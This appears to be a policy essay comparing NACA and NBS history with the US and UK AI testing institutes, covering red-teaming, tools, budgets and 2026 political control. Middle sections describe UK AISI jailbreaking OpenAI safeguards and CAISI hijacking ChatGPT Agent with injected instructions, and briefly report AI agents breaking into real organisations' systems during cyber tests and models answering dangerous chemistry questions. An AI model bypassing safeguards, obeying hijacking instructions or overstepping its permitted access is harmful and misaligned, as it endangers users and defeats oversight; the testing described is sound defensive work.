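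Manufacturers did much of the work themselves. Some enlarged the exit to improve cooling, and a few lost the whole reduction in drag. Others did better with adjustable flaps around the edge. Engineers at Vought worked out that NACA's early designs cooled the engine only by letting far too much air through, which wasted power. Theodore Theodorsen, a physicist at Langley, later reached the same conclusion by measuring the flow inside the cowling.

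NACA preferred to talk about savings. In 1928 it told the press that a cowling would cost about $25 to install and could save the industry more than $5 million a year, which was more than Congress had given NACA in total since 1915. A paper of January 1933, which Roland reprints, estimated that six pieces of research could save more each year than NACA had received in eighteen years. The calculation applied the results to as many aircraft as were flying in 1932, so it showed possible rather than actual use.

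Hubert Townend at NPL, another of the older laboratories, developed a ring that fitted around the cylinders of a radial engine, and he published his results before NACA did. Aircraft makers would therefore have had one way to reduce the engines' drag even if Langley had never worked on the problem. The Martin B-10 bomber gives some idea of the difference NACA made. It first flew with Townend rings and had a top speed of 195 miles an hour. George Lewis, NACA's director of research, urged Glenn Martin to change to the NACA cowling, and the top speed rose to 225. The army bought more than 100 B-10s. Hansen suggests that the cowling may have won Martin the contract over Boeing, whose B-9 used the ring.

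The B-10 is unusually good evidence because the manufacturer is named, the alternative is known and the gain was measured. NACA had a similar success with engine placement. When it tried the cowling on a Fokker with three engines, the cowling worked as expected on the nose engine but did nothing for the two engines mounted below the wing. Weick's team then tested a cowled engine in 21 positions around a wing and found that the best was directly in line with the wing, with the propeller well ahead of it. NACA passed this result in confidence to the army, the navy and American manufacturers, which gave them a lead of several months over European firms. After 1932 nearly all American transports and bombers with radial engines on the wing, including the Douglas DC-3 and the Boeing B-17, had them in roughly that position.

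### Conferences and numbered wings

The conference where the cowling question arose became an annual event. In 1926, 46 people attended, and in 1936 more than 300 attended each of two sessions. Guests took an overnight steamer from Washington, toured the laboratory, listened to the staff and proposed research. The conference was partly for show, and Lewis insisted on talks that even the least informed guest could follow. It still mattered to manufacturers, because they had no seats on NACA's main committee. In 1927 Edward Warner, a former Langley physicist, proposed adding three or four manufacturers to the principal technical committees, but Lewis blocked this.

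According to Roland, companies that could afford to send someone heard about results months before publication, which gave them an advantage over smaller rivals. He adds that manufacturers tended to ask about the next aircraft they hoped to sell, and NACA felt some obligation to deal with each request, which hurt its long-term research.

The use of wing sections is easier to trace than the use of conversations, because an aircraft's specification usually names its section. Defense Media Network describes the 1933 family as a best-seller with designers in the United States and abroad. The DC-3 had a NACA 2215 at the root of its wing, and the Cessna 172, a light aircraft from the 1950s, had the 2412. Britain's Spitfire had a 2213 at the root, which is 13 per cent thick. NACA had not tested that thickness, so the Spitfire's designers evidently chose a shape between the measured ones, as Jacobs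 and colleagues had intended.

Letters from manufacturers are more ambiguous. In January 1932 the aircraft maker Chance Vought thanked NACA for data on the 2412 that "came to hand at just the right moment". The letter survives because NACA put it in a file of praise that it compiled for a friendly congressman, which Roland also reprints. The letter shows that a designer wanted a particular table a year before the full report came out, but not how the designer used it.

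James Doolittle, NACA's last chairman, wrote in the foreword to Roland's history that the agency had contributed significantly to every American aircraft built while the country was rising to world leadership in aviation. Roland is much more cautious and concludes that the evidence does not show how good NACA was. Universities, the armed services and the manufacturers' own design teams were all improving aircraft at the same time, and nobody has yet isolated NACA's share. The agency also missed jet propulsion, came late to helicopters, and stayed too long with airships and seaplanes. Roland admits to noticing NACA's failings more than its virtues.

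Hansen's and Roland's assessments conflict less than they first appear to, because Hansen followed one piece of research from a question to finished aircraft, while Roland judged a whole agency over 43 years. Some results clearly changed specific aircraft, but it is harder to estimate from those cases what share of American aviation's success came from the agency's research. A similar estimate would be no easier for the AI institutes.

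### Faults that OpenAI fixed

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the fullest record of the institutes' findings changing a product. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would find a way past a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again.

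UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the vulnerabilities were configuration mistakes that let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering any check. In response to the reports, OpenAI changed the product's software, corrected its policy enforcement, and further trained some of its classifiers, the models that sort harmful messages from harmless ones. It also tested its monitors against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found.

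In July 2025, CAISI found two ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. CAISI's staff got past those protections by hijacking the agent, which means feeding it instructions that made it act against its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach during that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

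OpenAI has a motive to praise government partners, as NACA's clients did, but its account is more specific than a letter of thanks. It describes what the testers found and what kind of change followed, but gives no figure like the Hawk's 19 miles an hour. UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, and found that developing a new universal jailbreak now set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. Neither organisation published how many hours a jailbreak took before and after the changes.

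Companies also report the institutes' work in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. The card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* has separate sections on hacking tests by CAISI and UK AISI. UK AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request in its test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI responded by updating the safeguards several times, but that UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

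Nearly all the documented changes are to the safeguards around a model. The engineers who train OpenAI's classifiers clearly used UK AISI's results, but OpenAI's account describes no change in how it trained the main models. Other developers can learn a little from the account, such as the need to check their own products for routes that bypass the monitor, but OpenAI and the institutes did not share the details of the attacks.

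### Who uses Inspect

In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that governments, companies and academics around the world were using Inspect and its companion tools. Beaumont gave no numbers, but several users are easy to identify. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has used Inspect to run benchmarks for its public database. In *SafetyRepro*, academic researchers compared Inspect with other testing programs. UK AISI created the Inspect Evals library with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and Canada's Vector Institute, and the library accepts evaluations from volunteers.

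METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, is the most informative case. It had already built its own testing program, Vivaria, but stopped developing new features for it in favour of Inspect. Like Martin, METR was an expert user with a working alternative, and it judged the government's product good enough to replace its own.

Inspect is a measurement tool, so a long list of users mainly shows that testers value it. A developer could also use it in design, by comparing two versions of a model during training and keeping the better one, but companies seldom publish such decisions.

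### Buyers and regulators

NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced an agreement to help government departments with choices such as which of two chatbots will handle their own documents accurately and securely. The other party, the General Services Administration, buys goods and services for the whole federal government and runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can try out and adopt AI systems.

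Under the agreement of March 2026, CAISI is to help develop ways of testing AI systems on agencies' real work. The planned results include guidelines for assessing a system before an agency uses it and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. The announcement is evidence of demand for CAISI's expertise, but not yet evidence of use. That would require a case in which an agency chose a different product, or rejected one, because of a CAISI method.

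Private buyers have received plenty of advice, but there are few records of them acting on it. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* cited UK AISI's jailbreaks and urged firms in finance, health care and law to stop relying on a supplier's reputation. It did not name a firm that had changed a purchase as a result.

Few formal rules include the institutes' methods. The International Network's guide builds on CAISI's draft guidance on benchmarks, but evaluators don't have to follow either document. The EU AI Office has legal authority, but that is little evidence of the quality of its tests.

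Federal agencies could still influence design through purchasing. If they required a certain score on a test of resistance to hijacking, developers who wanted the business would train their models to reach it. Such a requirement, a specification in Vincenti's scheme, would not show developers how to reach the score, whereas Weick's tests showed manufacturers where to put the engine.

### Do others already produce this knowledge?

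When Britain announced its institute in 2023, critics argued that it might duplicate work companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The criticism had some merit, because some of the best-known methods came from outside government. In 2025, METR introduced the time horizon as a general measure of what AI agents can do, and UK AISI's estimates for hacking use the same idea. Epoch AI publishes benchmark results for new models without any government role. The GPT-5.5 system card lists tests by Irregular, a private security company, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour, as well as tests by the two institutes.

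Companies also find faults themselves. OpenAI's staff and several outside groups tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse for more than 5,000 hours in three campaigns. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI had both already reported incidents of their own when UK AISI disclosed, in August 2026, the misconduct of their agents in its cyber tests. Anthropic had searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations.

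NACA met a similar objection in 1931, when Frank Tichenor, editor of the magazine *Aero Digest*, ridiculed the idea that manufacturers needed a government laboratory to calculate the gain from a cowling when their own pilots could measure the speed. Tichenor was right that a pilot could have measured the gain on the Fokker's nose engine. On the wing engines, though, a pilot would have found that the cowling made no difference, and might reasonably have given up on it. NACA had to test 21 arrangements to find the reason, using a wind tunnel that no manufacturer had.

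Governments hold secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private testers cannot easily get. This is a better reason for a state body to test AI models than its access to companies' systems, which defenders of the AI institutes can also cite. For the work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also let the testers read the private reasoning of its monitors and switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. A university could not have found the same faults from outside, or not nearly as quickly, but a company can grant a private tester the same access under contract.

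The institutes' access to models also depends on others' permission. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The next month a British minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Langley, by contrast, owned its wind tunnels and could test its own wings at any time.

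Neutrality is a good reason not to leave testing to the AI companies. An institute has no model to sell, and it can put rival products through the same test and publish embarrassing results, as UK AISI did in August 2026. Neutrality is a weaker reason to prefer an institute to METR or Epoch AI, which don't sell models either. The argument also applies better to UK AISI than to CAISI, whose mandate includes defending American industry and whose published evaluations mostly concern Chinese models.

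The best argument for a public laboratory is that it can publish work no firm has a reason to publish. OpenAI had filtered dangerous material out of the training text for GPT-4o and used the same filters for the open-weight models it released in August 2025, so the idea behind *Deep Ignorance* was not new to the industry. But OpenAI did not release a matching model trained without the filter, which an outsider would need to measure the filter's effect. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues released models trained with and without the filter. They also reported their failed attempt with false biology, which a company would have had no reason to share with rivals.

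UK AISI had partners on both *Deep Ignorance* and the poisoning study, so a non-profit or a company might have done something similar without it. The institute still has a much stronger claim to have added something through these experiments, and through a free tool that METR preferred to its own, than through running finished models on public benchmarks, which Epoch AI would do anyway.

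## Case histories of secrecy, funding and political control

A public laboratory can publish findings that no firm would, but only as long as its government allows it. NACA kept much of its wartime work confidential, and a Commerce Secretary once tried to force out the director of NBS over a test result. CAISI lost a director in April 2026, and in June it lost much of its freedom to publish.

### NACA's wartime reports

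NACA began restricting some of its best work before the United States entered the war. In June 1939 Eastman Jacobs described the first laminar-flow wing sections in an Advance Confidential Report, which NACA sent only to approved readers. In its public annual report for that year, NACA stated how much the new sections reduced drag but kept their shapes secret. During the war it issued hundreds of confidential and restricted papers to the army, the navy and manufacturers with military contracts, so the designers who needed the data most urgently had it. University researchers and small firms mostly had to wait.

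After the war NACA removed the security markings and reprinted the papers in a series called Wartime Reports. It left the text unchanged, even in papers that nobody had edited, to distribute them quickly. The 1939 report had been secret for more than six years. Declassified papers could still be hard to find, as Coe discovered in the 1970s with the drag clean-up summaries.

Secrecy could also exclude the laboratory itself. Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, describes how Britain gave the US Army two of Frank Whittle's jet engines in 1941, with drawings and two technicians to help copy them. General Henry Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces, kept NACA out of the project, and NACA lost standing with the military and industry. Negrel puts much of the blame on NACA, which knew about jets but stifled junior staff who might have studied them. Still, a laboratory can hardly prepare the research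 its government will need next if it doesn't know what the government is building.

### The halt of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave security agencies a larger role in testing AI models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, summarised the order in a letter to the White House. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

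A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI went on testing and advising other agencies. According to the Journal's story, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The dispute was therefore partly about who would control the testing.

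On 5 May the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page was gone within a week. The Journal's sources said the White House had ordered its removal.

The halt was only partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July on its cover but gives the company's market value on 17 July, so it probably came out after 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. In October the company Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and in November NIST published the draft guidance on uplift. Associated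 Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November) therefore overstates the halt in reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI had published almost nothing devoted to an American model since 2024, so in that respect the instruction changed little. CAISI also stopped publishing some findings about Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI no longer reported whether these models repeated propaganda or censored their answers. The administration had told CAISI in its own AI Action Plan to study this and publish evaluations where appropriate. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, and has no section on propaganda.

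Outsiders have had trouble learning the current rules. In August members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it limited access to advanced models, in an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. In September the government settled a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit. Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents about the voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

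The UK AI Security Institute kept publishing. In July it released results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its September report on GPT-6 Astra's misconduct in the institute's simulations was the most detailed recent government criticism of an American model.

### The battery additive AD-X2

NBS had faced a different kind of political pressure in 1953, over a powder for car batteries. Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, sold AD-X2, a mixture of mostly sodium and magnesium sulphates, to revive worn-out lead-acid batteries. NBS had tested battery additives for decades and told the public they did no good. Ritchie insisted that his was different, and many satisfied customers and several senators took his side. In 1952 NBS compared treated batteries with untreated ones and found no useful difference. A separate investigation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a Senate committee,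 found some effects, which Ritchie treated as vindication.

Early in 1953 the Post Office relied on NBS's evidence to bar Ritchie's company from using the mail. Sinclair Weeks, a manufacturer who had just become Commerce Secretary, had the order suspended, and in March he demanded the resignation of Allen Astin, the bureau's director. Weeks told senators that NBS had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place", which implied that continued sales of the powder were evidence that it worked.

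Scientific societies protested at once, and newspapers reported that hundreds of the bureau's staff might resign. In April Weeks agreed to keep Astin on while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. He reinstated Astin permanently in August. That autumn the Academy's committee concluded that NBS had done the work well and that AD-X2 had no merit. Astin remained director until 1969.

A second committee, appointed to review the functions of NBS, recommended moving its weapons work to the Defense Department, and the bureau lost a large part of its staff that September. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its case against Ritchie's advertising in 1956, a better outcome for him than the science warranted.

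The dispute was about a measurement, which helped Astin. NBS had published its position, the powder was on sale, and any competent laboratory could repeat the battery test. The Academy's committee could therefore check the bureau's work and report that it was right.

### CAISI's directors

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director, and he did not get the job back. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials told the Journal that the administration's feud with the company led to his removal. Nobody appears to have complained about a test, so a panel of scientists would have had nothing to review.

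His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Department of Energy in Trump's first term and resigned in July after three months. Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also run CAISI temporarily. The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Khanna called the departure a resignation in one paragraph of his letter and a White House ouster in another, while other accounts describe a resignation.

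In November, while Raman was still acting director, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The AP cited two former officials who did not want to be named, and the White House did not answer its specific questions. Critics feared officials might alter or suppress findings to suit AI companies. Others hoped the connection would bring the centre more attention and money.

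An institute can be close to political leaders and still publish. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister and that its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Britain may find it easier to be candid because the companies it embarrasses are mostly American.

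CAISI, by contrast, was under political control but had little influence. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in June, apparently only days after CAISI had tested one of them. Transformer found that the evaluations hardly affected the decision, which emerged from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

### How NACA stayed out of the Commerce Department

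NACA was better protected than NBS or CAISI because it belonged to no department. In December 1925, the Commerce Department added a section to a Senate bill on civil aviation that would have moved NACA into the department and made an assistant secretary its chairman. The Senate's commerce committee approved the text without the knowledge of NACA, the army or the navy. When one senator learned that both services objected, he polled his colleagues, and they removed the section.

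By 1932 there was a new proposal to put NACA under Commerce and merge it with NBS. NACA's chairman, Joseph S. Ames, argued against it in a letter to a friendly congressman and an attached memorandum (Ames 1932, *Joseph S. Ames to F. H. LaGuardia*). NACA coordinated research for the army, the navy and the Commerce Department, all of which had seats on the committee. He warned that if one of the three controlled NACA, the other two would stop trusting it with their problems and set up their own research programmes, at greater cost. He also expected NACA to lose good members, who served without pay and, he thought, valued the dignity of sitting on an independent body.

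Ames was defending his own institution and probably exaggerated some of his predictions, because NBS did respected work inside the Commerce Department. But he was right about where NACA's strength lay, since the army and navy had already saved it once. The proposal failed, as did another attempt at the end of the year.

CAISI also has customers who want to preserve it. OpenAI spoke to officials in support of the centre and publicly called for it to have more money and responsibility. But a company's support does little to reassure people who fear that the centre is too friendly to industry. The security agencies would be the natural counterparts of the army and navy, which were NACA's customers, but in 2026 some of the agencies' allies in the White House wanted to take over CAISI's work.

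Negrel writes that by 1958 the Eisenhower administration thought NACA was too independent for an agency with such a large budget, and believed that its structure, unchanged for more than forty years, was inefficient. The administration preferred to create NASA.

### What the laboratories had to spend

Published figures for the AI institutes' budgets conflict, mainly because they include different things. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives CAISI's appropriation as $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

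The Associated Press reported that CAISI's $10 million was about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of about $80 million. Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. If that ratio was based on Transformer's own figure of $15 million for CAISI, UK AISI had slightly under $90 million, which is close to the Associated Press figure. In mid-2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put the ratio at one to ten, but it compared CAISI's yearly $10 million with UK AISI's initial funding of £100 million, which is not directly comparable with an annual budget.

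Negrel gives NACA's appropriations as $5,000 in 1915 and $101 million in 1958. US consumer prices have risen about 33-fold since 1915, 19-fold since the 1920s and 11-fold since 1958. The row for 1915 to 1928 uses NACA's boast that Congress had given it less than $5 million in total.

| Laboratory and period | Yearly budget at the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| NACA, 1915 | $5,000 | About $160,000 |
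| NACA, average for 1915 to 1928 | Under $400,000 | Under $7.5 million |
| NACA, 1958 | $101 million | About $1.15 billion |
| CAISI, 2026, appropriation only | $10 million | $10 million |
| CAISI, 2026, with the loan | $15 million | $15 million |
| UK AISI, 2026, implied by press reports | $80 million to $90 million | $80 million to $90 million |

Adjusted for inflation, CAISI's annual budget is larger than NACA's average in the years when NACA built the variable-density and propeller wind tunnels and tested the first good engine cowling. CAISI's small budget alone therefore can't explain why it has produced no catalogue of design data.

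Adjusting for inflation with consumer prices overstates CAISI's buying power, because the things it needs have risen in price much more than consumer goods. A second proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* (2025), reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the maximum salary of most government employees, and senior researchers at least five times as much. Langley, by contrast, could hire young engineers who had few better offers.

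Staff numbers are harder to compare. NACA had one employee in 1915 and more than 8,000 in 1958. Transformer reported that UK AISI had over three times as many staff as CAISI in July 2026. This difference may partly explain why the developers' documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found but none that CAISI had found. Another possible explanation is that CAISI reported faults that the companies did not mention.

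### Borrowed models

Langley could make and test a new wing whenever it had a question, but CAISI has similar freedom only with open-weight models. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, its staff downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers, using the settings that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, recommended for that model. They used the American models through the developers' cloud services.

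The developers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as programs that screen requests, so that CAISI could measure the models' full hacking ability. The refusals trained into the models were still active. This access allowed CAISI to measure what each outer safeguard adds, but not to separate the effect of refusal training.

A Chinese model can be hard to test before its weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI initially ran only a few hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot was hosting it. They estimated its overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for the other models.

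No law requires an American company to give CAISI access to a model or to act on its findings. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position, because companies can restrict their access or stop using them. Tests that might embarrass a developer are therefore easiest to run on foreign open-weight models, and CAISI's publications fit this pattern.

### Proposals for a stronger centre

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that limited the bill to $20 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed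 in July that the centre could use more resources, especially for recruitment.

Establishing CAISI by law would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who doubt that it will last, but would not necessarily protect its findings. Congress had established NBS by law half a century before Weeks demanded Astin's resignation. To protect publication, Congress would have to require it, define the exceptions, and specify who could invoke them.

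In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a much larger centre, CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It estimated that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Much of the design concerns computing secure enough to hold a company's complete model without foreign spies stealing it. The computing cluster could be small. Researchers have suggested 128 to 512 advanced processors, while Meta used 16,000 to train Llama-3.1 405B.

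A secure cluster would be the closest equivalent to Langley's ownership of its wind tunnels, though companies would still have to hand over their models. It would also cost far more than the Full-Scale Tunnel, whose price of just over a million dollars is roughly $20 million in 2026 money. The CAISI+ design would give the director direct access to the president and the National Security Council. This might give the centre the influence it lacked in June 2026, but it would also bring the centre closer to the people who had stopped it from publishing.

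The federation's other proposal, the National AI Laboratory, would be more independent of government. The Commerce Department would fund it and an outside organisation would run it, much as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The operator could pay more than the civil service and give researchers freedom to publish. A small version with a few dozen people might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation points to a software laboratory with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

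This arrangement would have made it harder for the White House to dismiss a director within days, because the director would work for the operator. Commerce would still control the contract and the money. The federation reports that experts recommend letting the sponsor of such a laboratory decide what to study and the laboratory decide how. That would protect the laboratory's methods from interference, but a sponsor could still decline to have American models studied at all.

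Other proposals would move CAISI without much changing its independence. H.R. 9363 calls for a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered transferring it to the Department of Energy, War or State because they worry that Commerce's duty to promote economic growth conflicts with safety testing. Ames would have recognised the problem of housing a laboratory in a department with its own interests, but a defence department would probably have more reason than Commerce to keep results secret.

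### How much should stay secret?

Some tests need secrecy. The federation gives the example of an evaluation that uses information about nuclear weapon design. It is also dangerous to publish a way round a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed the flaw. Scale AI kept the 600 questions in its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, private so that developers could not train models on them.

Scale still published useful findings about the questions, which concern chemistry with both harmless and harmful applications. About 30 models averaged 50 per cent accuracy, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models often recognised that a question could have a dangerous use and answered it anyway. This suggests that developers need to teach a model how to respond to danger as well as how to notice it. Outsiders can't repeat the test, but they can look for the same problem in their own tests.

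Publishing scores for American models is more contentious. An official could argue that a table of hacking scores shows a foreign intelligence service which model is most worth stealing. Scores for an unreleased model also reveal what a company is about to sell, which is a good reason to delay publication until release. But once a model is on sale, a foreign service can test it. CAISI has further weakened the security argument by publishing such scores itself. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 included scores for writing software exploits from three American models, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all measured with the outer safeguards off. If those figures were safe to publish as a comparison for a Chinese model, it is hard to see why a report on the American models themselves would be too dangerous.

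Budd accepted that the NSA had a role but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help companies and independent researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models let American businesses avoid them. The senators who wrote in August argued that clear public standards would protect the incentive to build and use American models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that officials should publicly justify such consequential decisions.

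Secrecy also removes the defence that worked for Astin. If an official softened an unpublished assessment to please a company, outside scientists would not know to protest. A confidential review by an independent panel could catch some such changes, but only if the panel saw the original results.

As a compromise, a laboratory could withhold results for a time and then release them, as NACA did. NACA's delays would be far too long for AI. Engineers could still use the 1939 report on laminar flow after the war, but an assessment withheld for six years would describe an AI model that nobody used any more. CAISI could instead publish its findings on a fault as soon as the developer had fixed it, when other companies might still be building the same fault into their next models.
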